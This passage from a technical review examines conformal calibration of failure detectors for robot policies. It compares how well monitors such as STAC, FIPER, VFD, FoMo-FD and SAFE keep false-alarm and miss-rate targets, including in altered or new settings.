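Luo and colleagues limit misses by calibrating on failures instead. They use a safety score, in which low values mean danger, but the method is the same with a failure score. Take $m$ failed rollouts and a target miss rate $\beta$. Set the threshold at the $j$-th smallest failed score, where $j$ is $(m+1)\beta$ rounded down, and flag every rollout that scores at least that much. A new failure is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ positions, so the probability of missing it is at most $j/(m+1) \le \beta$. (Their published rule has a slightly looser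 bound, $\epsilon + 1/(m+1)$ for a setting of $\epsilon$, so they aim a little below the target to compensate.)

A 5% miss rate therefore needs at least 19 failed rollouts, and Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 to keep false alarms down. They say that the stronger guarantee, which gives high confidence about one particular threshold, needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples. The inequality they use would require about 600 for a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, which overstates the difference between the two guarantees. The exact calculation used above for false alarms also works here, and it requires 59.

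They first tested a warning system for drivers on recorded driving from nuScenes and a similar dataset from Lyft. Trajectron++ forecast the movements of other road users, and the score was their forecast distance to the car, adjusted so that anyone straight ahead counted as closer. A situation was unsafe if the actual distance fell below a cut-off. To keep the examples exchangeable, the researchers used only one trajectory from each scene. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration on nuScenes, the miss rate stayed within the bound on average over 100 random splits, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. The result is impressive, but the task was easier than detecting harm because "unsafe" was defined by the same distance that the system was forecasting.

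Their second test was about whether a robot gripper would fail to pick up an object, and it shows how much depends on the score:

| Score | Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network's estimate of success | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Neural network's estimate of success | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Random number | 5–10% | Within the bound | 90–95% |

The guarantee held even for the random number, but only because the monitor flagged almost everything.

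Luo and colleagues also argue that the miss rate varied little between splits, citing variances on the Lyft data between 0.001 and 0.0024. The standard deviation, which is easier to interpret, was 3.1 percentage points with the target set at 2% and 3.7 with it set at 6%. Chance would produce roughly this much variation with about 50 unsafe examples, which supports their claim that misses didn't cluster. With this much variation, the miss rate in any one split could easily be twice the target.

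Failed rollouts are usually scarce. If 1% of runs fail, collecting 19 failures takes about 1,900 runs. Engineers can deliberately cause failures, because the method doesn't depend on how common they are, but they have to be the kind that will occur later. Ward and colleagues, for example, made a simulated robot fail by recolouring the object it was pushing or reducing the friction. Calibrating on those runs would limit missed failures under these disturbances, but might not under others.

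With enough acceptable and failed rollouts, an engineer can calculate two thresholds, one that limits false alarms and one that limits misses. If the false-alarm threshold is the lower of the two, it satisfies both targets. If it is higher, no single threshold is sure to meet both, and the engineer can find a better score, loosen a target, or send rollouts that score between the two thresholds to a person for review. With human review, the monitor would on average flag at most a share $\alpha$ of acceptable rollouts on its own and clear at most a share $\beta$ of failed ones.

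### A conformal threshold on generalized regret

Nakamura and colleagues don't calibrate their score this way, so what follows is a construction from the steps above and not a tested method:

1. Fix everything that affects the regret: the reward weights and temperature, the number of candidate plans and how the planner samples them, or the neighbourhood width for a generative planner.
2. Run the robot in the setting where it will work, and have people label the rollouts as acceptable or failed without seeing their regret.
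3. Calculate generalized regret at every replanning step of each acceptable rollout and keep the highest value.
4. Use the $k$-th smallest of these values as the threshold.

For example, if reviewers had labelled 79 of the 96 simulated scenes as acceptable, a 5% target would put the threshold at the 76th-smallest of their scores. Unlike the top-share rule, this threshold flags more runs when more go wrong. In a later batch of 100 runs, it would raise about five false alarms and up to two correct ones if two runs failed, or about three false alarms and up to 40 correct ones if 40 failed.

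Engineers could also add up regret over a scene, as Nakamura and colleagues do, or average it. The proof still holds as long as they combine regret the same way for every rollout.

Within one setting, calibration lets a reward-based planner get a controlled false-alarm rate from lost reward alone, so only a generative planner needs a score based on probabilities. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every canonical regret ten times as large, but recalibrating multiplies the threshold by ten too, so the monitor flags the same rollouts as before. This doesn't hold for generalized regret, because the multiplier changes the probabilities unevenly and can reorder the rollouts.

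Calibration can't fix a score that ranks runs poorly. The collision in the open plaza scores at most 0.05, so it will probably fall below a threshold set on ordinary runs. The monitor will then miss the collision even though its false-alarm rate is correct.

The guarantee also covers only the whole mixture of runs, as it did for Chang and Ahmed's three cities. If half of the acceptable runs take place in corridors, where regret tends to be high, and half in plazas, an overall false-alarm rate of 10% could consist of 20% in corridors and none in plazas. Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each group separately, which gives each its own guarantee. Each group then needs enough rollouts of its own, and a group that nobody anticipated has no threshold. Moving the robot somewhere new can also break exchangeability.

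### After the run and during it

Generalized regret depends on what people did after the robot chose an action, so the robot can't calculate it when making the choice. If the planner looks four seconds ahead, the regret of a decision can be calculated four seconds later at the earliest, which may be after a collision. Nakamura and colleagues use the score to sort logs, where this delay doesn't matter, and leave monitors that anticipate failures to future work.

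The method of Luo and colleagues separates a true safety score, known only afterwards, from a substitute that the robot can calculate at the time. Engineers could use generalized regret as the true score and define a failed decision as one whose regret exceeds some level. The substitute could be the spread of the forecasts, the output of a neural network trained to predict regret, or any other score the robot can calculate live. Calibrating the substitute on past failed decisions, with one from each rollout, would limit the share of failed decisions that pass without a warning.

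The guarantee does not require an accurate substitute, because a poor one only causes more false alarms. But the guarantee is for high regret, so any weakness of regret as a definition of failure is also a weakness of the guarantee. For example, it does not cover collisions whose regret scores are too low.

### Probabilities that match frequencies

A monitor can also aim for calibration in the weather forecaster's sense, with success probabilities that match observed frequencies. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, work out how to do this for a robot that is still in the middle of a task. At each time $t$, a predictor uses the history so far, $h_t$, to estimate the probability $f(h_t)$ that the run will succeed. The outcome $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. They measure the error with a sequential version of the Brier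 score,

$$\text{BS}(t) = E\left[(f(h_t) - Y)^2\right] = E\left[(f - \eta)^2\right] + E\left[\eta(1-\eta)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the actual success rate among runs that received the prediction $f$. The first term measures how far the stated probabilities are from the real frequencies. The second measures how well the predictions separate successes from failures. If half of all runs succeed, a predictor that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, so its first term is zero. Its second term is 0.25, because it can't distinguish one run from another.

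The prediction that minimises this score is the expected outcome given the history. In reinforcement learning this is the value function, and researchers have long estimated it with temporal-difference learning. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues borrow that technique. Instead of comparing every prediction with the final outcome, they train each one to match the next one and only the last to match the outcome:

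$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left(f(h_t) - f(h_{t+1})\right)^2 + \left(f(h_T) - Y\right)^2$$

During training, the later prediction in each pair comes from a slightly older copy of the network, which keeps the process stable.

They tested the method on vision-language-action models. One test used 532 runs of a real robot arm picking up and placing objects, and retrained an existing failure detector, SAFE, with this loss. On tasks the detector hadn't seen in training, the Brier score fell from 0.213 to 0.153, while the AUROC rose only from 0.700 to 0.708. In a simulated benchmark with the same robot model, the Brier score improved from 0.255 to 0.218, but the AUROC fell from 0.690 to 0.651. So more accurate probabilities don't always make it easier to tell failures from successes. Across all the trained detectors and benchmarks, though, lower Brier scores tended to go with higher AUROCs (a rank correlation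 of −0.69).

Even when a monitor's probabilities are accurate, its false-alarm rate can change between settings. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor gives every run either a 90% or a 40% chance of success and flags the 40% group. If 20% of runs are in that group, the monitor flags 10% of the successful runs. In a harder setting where half the runs are in that group, it flags 31% of the successful runs, although its probabilities are still correct. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore add a conformal band on top of their predictor when they want to stop runs early.

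Probabilities allow a different kind of threshold, based on how bad it is to let a run fail compared with stopping it. If failure is five times as bad, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 20%. This rule stays sensible in any setting where the probabilities are accurate and the ratio is the same, even though the false-alarm rate changes. However, the probabilities may not stay accurate in a new setting. A predictor moved from the simulated benchmark to the real arm without retraining had a Brier score of 0.413, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%.

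## How well do calibrated thresholds work on generative robot policies?

Generalized regret can only be calculated in hindsight, so a monitor that has to stop a run before it fails needs a different score. Most research on this concerns robot arms, where generative planners are called policies. These policies have no reward, and an action's likelihood usually takes too long to calculate while the robot is moving.

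Researchers have built failure scores from the actions a policy samples or from the robot's camera images. They set a conformal threshold using only successful runs, whereas detectors such as SAFE also learn from failed runs. On runs that resemble the calibration runs, false alarm rates have mostly stayed near the target. The scores differ much more in which failures they detect, and some are only loosely related to harm.

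### Scores from the policy's own actions

A policy that keeps changing its plan may be about to fail. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes in full Sentinel, a monitor he and his colleagues first published in 2024. Its STAC component measures how consistent successive plans are. In one test, the policy samples 16 actions, executes eight and then samples 16 more. STAC can compare the two plans because the last eight actions of the old one cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one.

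Comparing single samples wouldn't work, because two good samples can take different routes. STAC draws a batch of samples for each plan and compares the two distributions. After $j$ replanning steps, the score is

$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D(p_i, q_{i+1})$$

where $p_i$ is one plan's distribution over the shared actions, $q_{i+1}$ is the next plan's, and $\hat D$ is a statistical distance estimated from the samples. Because the score adds up over the run, slight inconsistency can also set off an alarm if it lasts long enough.

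FIPER, the monitor of Römer and colleagues, measures how scattered the samples are at a single moment. It divides the space around the gripper into cells and finds the share $p_c$ of sampled positions in each cell $c$. The entropy at one future time step is

$$-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

and action-chunk entropy (ACE) adds this up over the whole plan. If half of the samples pass an obstacle tightly on the left and half tightly on the right, the entropy is only 1 bit, although the variance is large. If they scatter evenly over eight neighbouring cells, the entropy is 3 bits. A clear choice between two good options therefore scores lower than general indecision.

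High entropy can mean either that a policy hasn't learned what to do or that the task allows many good movements. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) try to isolate the first cause by comparing two copies of a policy fine-tuned on the same data in different orders. If both copies assign equal probability to going left and right, their disagreement is zero, however different the two routes are.

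Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), compares the velocity fields of two copies of a flow-matching policy. If these are $u^1$ and $u^2$, the KL divergence between the copies' action distributions is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^1 \,\|\, p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\, E_{x_s \sim p^1_s}\left[\|u^1_s(x_s) - u^2_s(x_s)\|^2\right] ds$$

where $s$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (the finished action). The monitor only has to subtract one velocity from the other at a few values of $s$, which avoids the slow divergence calculation that a likelihood needs. The copies share their pre-training and their data, though, so they can also share a mistake and agree on it.

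### Scores from what the robot sees

FIPER's second score measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. It uses two networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to reproduce the first network's outputs on images from successful runs. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar images, so the difference indicates novelty. Both networks take the policy's compressed version of the images as input, which should make them less sensitive to details that the policy doesn't use. FIPER sums each score, novelty and entropy, separately over recent time steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds.

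Other monitors use a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show next. Ward and colleagues train one on good runs of a two-armed robot. It takes recent images, joint positions and commands, and predicts a normal distribution for each value in a compressed version of the next images. The monitor's score is the average standard deviation of these distributions, so it rises as the predictions become less certain.

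Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, check what did happen. Their monitor, FoMo-FD, learns what the camera should show four steps later, given the last four images and the commands sent in between. When the real image arrives, it runs the flow-matching model backwards from that image to the noise $\hat\epsilon$ that would have produced it. The score is

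$$r = \left\|\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sigma}\right\|^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise used in training. An image that doesn't follow from the commands should lead back to improbable noise, far from zero. With a perfect model, the average score in normal operation would be 2,048 in every task, because the compressed image has 2,048 values. The score therefore has a natural scale, though Huang and colleagues still calibrate each task separately.

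Robot-WATCHDOG, by Rolland and colleagues, follows the objects. It tracks each object and the gripper on video, then measures how far each one is from the nearest path that the same object took in a demonstration. It also checks whether the objects' movements are correlated in the usual way. A plate that ends up in the wrong place raises the score even if the arm moved perfectly smoothly. (A second version trains a network to predict where the objects will go and uses its error as the score. It did worse overall, but better on a moving conveyor belt.)

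### Promised and achieved false-alarm rates

| Monitor | Test | Calibration runs per task | Target | False alarms | Misses | Mean time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Simulated box closing, familiar scenes | 50 | 5% | 6% | 0% | 7.2 s |
| STAC | Simulated box closing, altered scenes | 50 | 5% | 7% | 1% | 14.7 s |
| STAC | Real chair pushing | 10 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 9.8 s |
| FIPER, constant threshold | Five tasks, mostly altered scenes | 50 or 10 | 1–10% | 13% | 41% | 45% of time limit |
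| FIPER, conformal band | Same | 50 or 10 | 1–10% | 16% | 28% | 47% of time limit |
| FIPER, simple time-varying threshold | Same | 50 or 10 | 1–10%, no guarantee | 35% | 9% | 30% of time limit |
| VFD | Simulated and real tasks, mostly altered scenes | 20 or 10 | – | 19% | 37% | – |
| World-model uncertainty | Two-armed cable handling | 7 | 15% | 12% | 5% | – |
| FoMo-FD, wrist camera | Four surgical tasks | 19 | 5% | 2.5% | 4% | 0.98 s after failure began |

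(FIPER's figures are averages over ten targets from 1% to 10%. The miss rate for VFD follows from its balanced accuracy of 72%, the average of the shares of failed and successful runs that it classified correctly.)

The surgical study is the best test of the guarantee because it used the corrected quantile and its successful test runs came from the same conditions as its calibration runs. Each threshold was the largest of 19 calibration scores, and FoMo-FD flagged two of 80 new successful runs. Huang and colleagues calibrated several other scores on the same runs, for 14 combinations of score and camera in all. The false-alarm rates averaged 2.1%, and only one, at 7.5%, was above 5%, but some of these scores caught almost no failures.

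The 2.5% is partly luck. Across four FoMo-FD training runs with different random seeds, the average was 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points.

STAC also came close to its target in familiar scenes. Agia describes the threshold as the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, without the correction for the new run. Taken literally, that is the 48th-smallest of 50 scores, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 3/51, or 5.9%. The correction would lower the rate to 3.9%, so omitting it makes little difference with 50 runs.

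With only ten calibration scores, as in the chair test, no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate of 5% or less. Setting the threshold at the largest score guarantees only a rate of at most 1/11, or 9.1%. The one false alarm in ten successful runs is consistent with that limit, but one alarm is too little evidence to confirm it.

Ward and colleagues had only seven calibration runs for the two-armed robot, so their use of an uncorrected quantile makes the guarantee very approximate. For a 15% false-alarm target, the corrected threshold would be the largest of the seven scores, with an expected false-alarm rate of 12.5%. The uncorrected threshold would be close to the second-largest score, with an expected rate of about 25%. Their main score flagged 12% of good runs, which is within the target, but each random split of the data had only seven good runs to test, and the rate had a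 standard deviation of 17 percentage points across splits.

The other scores in that study are harder to explain. Five of the eight had false-alarm rates above 15%, and a random score reached 45%. A conformal threshold should limit false alarms even for a random score, and the missing correction accounts for only about 25%. Ward and colleagues suggest that the calibration and test runs may have differed because there were so few of them, and they acknowledge that their method violates the exchangeability assumption. A technician operated this robot remotely, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would perform on a generative policy. Ward and colleagues also tested a generative policy in simulation, where the changes in colour and friction generally raised the score, but they report no error rates for it.

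FIPER's conformal thresholds flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs, against an average target of 5.5%. Most of the excess may come from runs in altered scenes, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues deliberately altered the scenes in a little over 60% of the successful simulated runs and all of the successful real-robot runs. They also trained the novelty score on the same runs they used for calibration. They say this worked well, but it tends to make the threshold too low. The same caution about altered scenes applies to VFD's 19%.

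Robot-WATCHDOG also uses an uncorrected quantile, but it can't be included in this comparison because its published results count time steps instead of runs. Rolland and colleagues calibrate on human demonstrations, whose scores may differ from those of the policy's successful runs. In the surgical tasks, successful policy runs had median scores 2% to 8% lower than the demonstrations, and their scores varied less. A threshold set on demonstrations for those tasks would probably have been too high, causing fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

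### Choosing the threshold changes the result

FIPER's main result uses the simple time-varying threshold, which has no guarantee. The threshold at each time step is the average score plus a multiple of the standard deviation, with no correction for the many chances of a false alarm in one run. It caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. The false-alarm rate ranged from 7% for chair pushing to 56% for PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target.

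Römer and colleagues prefer this threshold because their main measure rewards early warnings. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, the same as the conformal band's. But if one run in 100 failed, about one in 39 of its alarms would be correct, compared with one in 23 for the band. The early warnings would be worth having if a false alarm meant a brief pause, but probably not if someone had to restart the robot in person.

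Neither a constant threshold nor a band is clearly better. FIPER's band caught many more failures than its constant threshold but raised slightly more false alarms. In the surgical tasks, changing FoMo-FD from a constant threshold to a band lowered the detection rate from 95.6% to 87.5%, with no false alarms. For action-chunk entropy in the same tasks, the band raised the false-alarm rate from zero to 17.5% and lowered the detection rate from 29% to 10%.

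Calibrating on only a few runs can also make a useful score look worse than it is. In the surgical tasks, entropy caught 29% of failures with its conformal threshold but 54% when the researchers chose the threshold afterwards to allow 5% false alarms in each task. Nobody could choose that threshold in advance, but the difference suggests that entropy missed some failures because its conformal threshold was higher than necessary.

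The detection times aren't directly comparable because Sentinel's are in seconds from the start of the run and FIPER's are shares of the time limit. Only Huang and colleagues measured the delay from the moment a failure began. Three annotators judged when each failure began, except for failures the researchers had caused in simulation. The delay averaged 0.98 s but ranged from 0.07 s for simulated blood on the camera to 3.4 s when a needle started in an unusual place.

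### The same scores in other researchers' tests

In each of these studies, the researchers' own method came first overall. Tests of those methods by other groups are therefore useful, although each group had to adapt the methods it borrowed.

Agia reported that STAC had a balanced accuracy above 90% on PushT. Römer and colleagues got 71% on rollouts from the same public dataset. They summed the score over the last 15 replanning steps instead of the whole run, which probably explains much of the difference. Failed runs often continue until the time limit, so a score summed over the whole run will eventually cross the threshold partly because the run is long. Römer and colleagues found that such scores worked much better on tasks where failed runs lasted longer, and that they gave late warnings. Flagging every run that exceeds a set duration would catch some of the same failures.

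Entropy alone averaged 74% balanced accuracy in the FIPER study, close to the full monitor's 78%. Nearly all of the difference came from the two real-robot tasks, which had 20 test runs each, so the evidence for adding the novelty score is weak. When Römer, Seeliger and colleagues tested entropy on larger policies that follow instructions in everyday language, its balanced accuracy fell to 61%. VFD beat the best alternative in that study because it raised fewer false alarms. The alternative, which measures how unfamiliar the images are, caught about 70% of failures, compared with 63% for VFD, but it also flagged 42% of successful runs.

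VFD also slows the policy down. On the real robot, comparing two copies added 89 milliseconds to each decision, making it take about 1.5 times as long. Using four copies raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78% but made each decision take 2.5 times as long. A faster version creates the second copy by adding random noise to the first one's weights. It added only 29 milliseconds and reached 68% balanced accuracy.

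Results differ most for world-model uncertainty. Ward and colleagues' score caught 95% of the cable failures, but Huang and colleagues' adaptation caught only 4% of the surgical failures from the wrist camera. The adaptation may not be a fair test of the original, because it measured the spread of 16 sampled predictions instead of a standard deviation that the network had learned to output. Huang and colleagues argue that the weakness is more basic, because a model's uncertainty can be low even when its prediction turns out to be wrong. FoMo-FD used the same world model and caught 96% by checking the image that arrived.

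That result depends heavily on the camera. From a fixed camera further away, FoMo-FD caught only 46% of failures, probably because the important movements happen at the tip of the instrument. A method that scores single images caught 47% from the same camera.

### Do the scores measure harm?

A robot can be uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation and still succeed. Ward and colleagues show a run in which the robot starts to grab a cable three times and backs off each time. None of these attempts is a failure, but the score tends to rise during such attempts because they were rare in the training data. It rises again shortly before the robot drops the cable. A threshold can separate the drop from the earlier attempts only if the score is higher before the drop.

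Novelty is an especially poor sign of failure. In the simulated box-closing task, Agia tested three detectors that compare camera images with those from earlier successful runs. They flagged only 2% to 5% of successful runs in familiar scenes, but all of them when the box was a different size. STAC flagged 7% of the successful runs with resized boxes. The policy could handle many of these boxes, and STAC had a better chance of recognising this because it tracked the policy's behaviour.

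STAC has the opposite weakness. It can miss failures in which the policy sticks to its plan, such as when the robot puts an object in the wrong place or stops moving altogether. In tests that consisted mostly of such failures, STAC caught only 44%. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making enough progress to finish in time. Together, the two detectors caught 93%, and the false-alarm rate rose by seven percentage points. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, so this detector can't prevent a sudden accident, but the delay is usually acceptable when a robot has stalled.

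The vision-language model assesses the task itself, which is more closely related to harm than any measure of uncertainty, but its accuracy varies widely. In the real chair test, GPT-4o caught nine of ten failures with no false alarms, and together with STAC it caught all ten with one false alarm. Huang and colleagues tried a similar monitor on the surgical tasks with a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. From the wrist camera, it caught 18% of failures and flagged 16% of successes, barely better than chance. Newer or larger models may do better. The vision-language models also had no conformal threshold in these tests, because they only output yes or no.

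Scores based only on a policy's actions can miss failures that appear in the effects of those actions. When researchers made a needle slip in the gripper during surgical tasks, neither entropy nor a score based on disagreement between three policies detected any of the 20 failures. The policy's choice of action may have stayed consistent even though the needle no longer moved with the gripper. FoMo-FD detected all 20. Without the commands as an input, its detection rate across all tasks fell from 96% to 83%, so part of its success comes from checking whether each command had its usual effect.

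A monitor that looks for unusual effects can still miss a bad result. In half of FoMo-FD's 14 misses, the robot failed to line up a ring with a post, though each movement may have had its normal effect. The monitor detected 98.7% of the 230 failures that the researchers had caused but 87.8% of the 90 that happened naturally, and the natural ones are probably a better guide to everyday use.

The surgical tests don't measure how often FoMo-FD would flag a harmless disturbance, because every run with blood on the lens or an extra needle in view counted as a failure, and the 80 successful runs had no such disturbances. The studies of FIPER and VFD included many successful runs in altered scenes, which is a harder and more useful test. FoMo-FD's much lower false-alarm rate in the table therefore doesn't mean it is better at ignoring harmless changes.

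Some direct evidence links VFD to task failure. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues ranked ten simulated tasks by VFD at the first camera image and compared the ranking with how often the policy failed at each task. Across three policies, the rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.71 for VFD and between −0.29 and 0.31 for entropy. VFD therefore gives some indication of which tasks are hard for a policy, though a scene that looks simple can become difficult once the robot touches something.

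Of the scores with a calibrated threshold, Robot-WATCHDOG's probably comes closest to measuring the effect on the task. It responds when the robot takes the wrong object, puts it in the wrong place or does things in the wrong order, even if the arm's movements look normal. Rolland and colleagues measured its performance with a calibrated threshold using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. Robot-WATCHDOG scored 0.68 on a public set of four tasks and 0.64 on two tasks of their own, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the best alternative.

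But it measures the distance from what demonstrators did, so a good solution that nobody demonstrated can also set off an alarm. It also needs separate, rigid objects to track, so it would be of little use for the cable or the surgical tissue. Rolland and colleagues left out tasks with fluids or soft materials.

Unlike regret, none of these scores compares the robot's action with a better available one. An engineer can learn from an alarm that a run is probably failing, but not whether a wrong prediction about a person caused it. The studies didn't test robots that have to plan around people. Römer and colleagues expect FIPER to work for navigation too, if the task has a clear goal and a time limit.

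Under that definition of failure, a robot that waits needlessly at a doorway but still arrives in time counts as a success, so its run could end up in the calibration set. If the wait produced a high score, it would raise the threshold and make similar delays harder to detect.

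## What happens to a calibrated threshold in a new setting?

A conformal threshold limits false alarms only on average over the contexts in the calibration data. If the robot moves to a context missing from that data, the limit no longer applies.

### An average over unequal contexts

In the two invented contexts from earlier, the scores of acceptable runs follow Normal(1, 0.3) in A and Normal(3, 0.6) in B. An engineer who calibrates to a 5% target on a large, equal mix of acceptable runs from both gets a threshold of about 3.77.

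| Context | Acceptable runs flagged | Failed runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 2% |
| Equal mix of both | 5% | 51% |

The overall false-alarm rate matches the engineer's target, but all the false alarms happen in context B. In context A, the threshold is higher than any score the robot produces, so the monitor never raises an alarm and misses every failure.

If the robot later spends 80% of its runs in B, the false-alarm rate rises to 8%, and no mix of A and B can push it above 10% as long as neither context changes. But in a new context C, where acceptable runs have scores distributed as Normal(4, 0.6), the same threshold flags 65% of them. The engineer could not have predicted this from data on A and B, however much they collected.

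Ward and colleagues point out that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour can all shift the scores, even when the robot stays in one place. They recommend adaptive calibration or refitting for long deployments.

Engineers can check for excess false alarms with a small number of runs. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, there is only a 1.6% chance that four or more of the first 20 acceptable runs set off an alarm, so four alarms are a good reason to recalibrate. A threshold that is too high for the new setting is harder to notice, because the failures it misses set off no alarm.

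### Moving a threshold to 12 altered suites

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a failure threshold in new settings without recalibrating it. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. A variant, LIBERO-PRO, moves the objects, changes the surroundings, or changes the objects' colour, texture or size. Applying each of the three changes to four groups of tasks gives 12 altered suites, and Lee and Har ran each suite 500 times.

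They calibrated each group of tasks on 50 successful runs under ordinary conditions. With a 5% target, the threshold was the 49th-smallest score, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 3.9% on ordinary runs. They then applied it unchanged to the altered versions, which they say the guarantee doesn't cover. They used a constant threshold because altered scenes can change how fast the robot works.

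The paper's own score, perturbation-based failure detection (PFD), compares the policy with four copies whose weights have small random changes. It measures how much the planned actions differ when every copy starts from the same noise. The table compares PFD with action-chunk entropy, the score from FIPER, on five of the suites.

| Altered suite | Runs that succeeded | Entropy: AUROC | Entropy: balanced accuracy | PFD: AUROC | PFD: balanced accuracy |
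|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, objects moved | 43.8% | 0.837 | 0.628 | 0.961 | 0.902 |
| Object tasks, objects moved | 21.0% | 0.428 | 0.499 | 0.640 | 0.613 |
| Object tasks, new surroundings | 75.8% | 0.779 | 0.608 | 0.803 | 0.667 |
| Object tasks, objects look different (Object-Obj) | 93.6% | 0.848 | 0.537 | 0.958 | 0.893 |
| Goal tasks, objects look different | 84.8% | 0.951 | 0.848 | 0.892 | 0.750 |
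| Average of all 12 | – | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.866 | 0.760 |

On Object-Obj, failed runs had higher entropy than successful ones 85% of the time, but with the transferred threshold the monitor scored barely above 0.5, the score for guessing. When it caught a failure, the alarm came on average 89% of the way through the run. The threshold was probably so high that the monitor caught only a few of the 32 failures.

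The change of setting may not explain the whole gap, because a threshold set for 5% false alarms isn't meant to maximise balanced accuracy. If the scores of successful and failed runs were normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.848 would allow a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at the best threshold, but only 0.69 at a threshold with exactly 5% false alarms. The remaining drop, from 0.69 to 0.54, could come from the change of setting, scores that aren't normal, or an unlucky set of 50 calibration runs. Balanced accuracy on ordinary LIBERO runs would help separate these causes, but Lee and Har report it only for the altered suites.

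They also don't report false alarms and misses separately. PFD's balanced accuracy of 0.893 on Object-Obj means its false-alarm rate there was at most 21%, but that bound is too loose to confirm a rate of 5%.

When objects moved in the object tasks, three of the five scores had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning they tended to give successful runs higher failure scores than failed runs. Recalibrating the threshold can't fix that. One possible reason is that the policy repeats a memorised movement. In a spatial task, for example, it carried a bowl to where the plate used to be. A policy that does this may produce very consistent actions, so a score based on inconsistency could miss the mistake.

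The score with the higher AUROC didn't always make the better monitor in a new setting. PFD had a higher AUROC than a simpler score, the variance of the policy's sampled actions, in all 12 suites. But its balanced accuracy was lower in four of them, one of which was nearly a tie.

Lee and Har also calibrated on a real arm picking up a green cup, then tested with a black one. A novelty score like FIPER's had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.908 compared with 0.825 for PFD, although it had averaged only 0.630 in simulation. They suggest novelty may be a better sign of failure when the robot has only one task in a fairly constrained scene.

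PFD also has a setting that may need to change, the size of the random changes to the weights. The best value for π0.5 was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real arm, where a value of 0.3 cut the AUROC to 0.40. Choosing the value took 20 successful and 10 failed runs with the green cup. So a new robot may need a retuned score as well as a new threshold.

### Tasks that the detector has not seen

*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to compute a failure score from the internal activations of a vision-language-action model. The training data combines successful and failed runs from several tasks, because activations during failures look similar across tasks. *SAFE* then tests the network on tasks left out of training, such as three of the ten in a LIBERO suite.

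The ranking held up fairly well. Averaged over four combinations of model and benchmark, the simpler version's AUROC fell from 0.814 on seen tasks to 0.780 on unseen ones, and a version with memory fell from 0.823 to 0.770. The best alternative on unseen tasks, which measures distances to stored activations, fell from 0.813 to 0.739. Some drops were larger than average. With the model π0-FAST, for example, the simpler version's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.804.

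There is less evidence about the threshold. The researchers calibrated a time-varying band on successful runs of the seen tasks and applied it to the unseen ones. The guarantee covers only new runs of the seen tasks, and even there it is approximate, because the researchers had also used the calibration runs to help choose the detector's settings. The main results are curves of balanced accuracy against detection time for a range of target false-alarm rates. Balanced accuracy combines false alarms and missed failures, so we can't tell from the curves whether a 5% target produced 5% false alarms on an unseen task.

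### Calibrating on deliberately altered runs

Engineers can also try adding data from the new conditions to the calibration set. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) alter ordinary tasks without changing the goal, such as by adding a distracting object or rewording the instruction. They rerun the policy on the altered tasks and add the results to SAFE's training data, its calibration data or both.

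The detectors were also tested on stronger changes. The simulated test used 2,406 runs of altered LIBERO tasks, and the real-world test added new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of failures caught), averaged over nine targets from 10% to 90%. SAFECAST here is the version trained and calibrated with altered runs.

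| Setup | Always guess failure: F1 | SAFE: F1 | SAFECAST: F1 | SAFE: swept ROC area | SAFECAST: swept ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.753 | 0.327 | 0.447 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.594 | 0.801 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 | 0.263 | 0.381 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.550 | 0.666 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE on both measures in all four setups. But on the real arm with π0, always predicting failure had a higher F1 than either method. SAFECAST's highest F1 at any target was 0.665. This is partly a weakness of F1, which ignores successful runs that the monitor correctly doesn't flag. About 58% of the runs failed, so flagging every run gives perfect recall and 58% precision, but such a monitor would be useless. The low scores still matter because they suggest that both methods missed many failures. With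 a 10% target, SAFECAST's F1 was 0.303. If alarms were right at least as often as chance, SAFECAST caught roughly a fifth of the failures and SAFE about a tenth.

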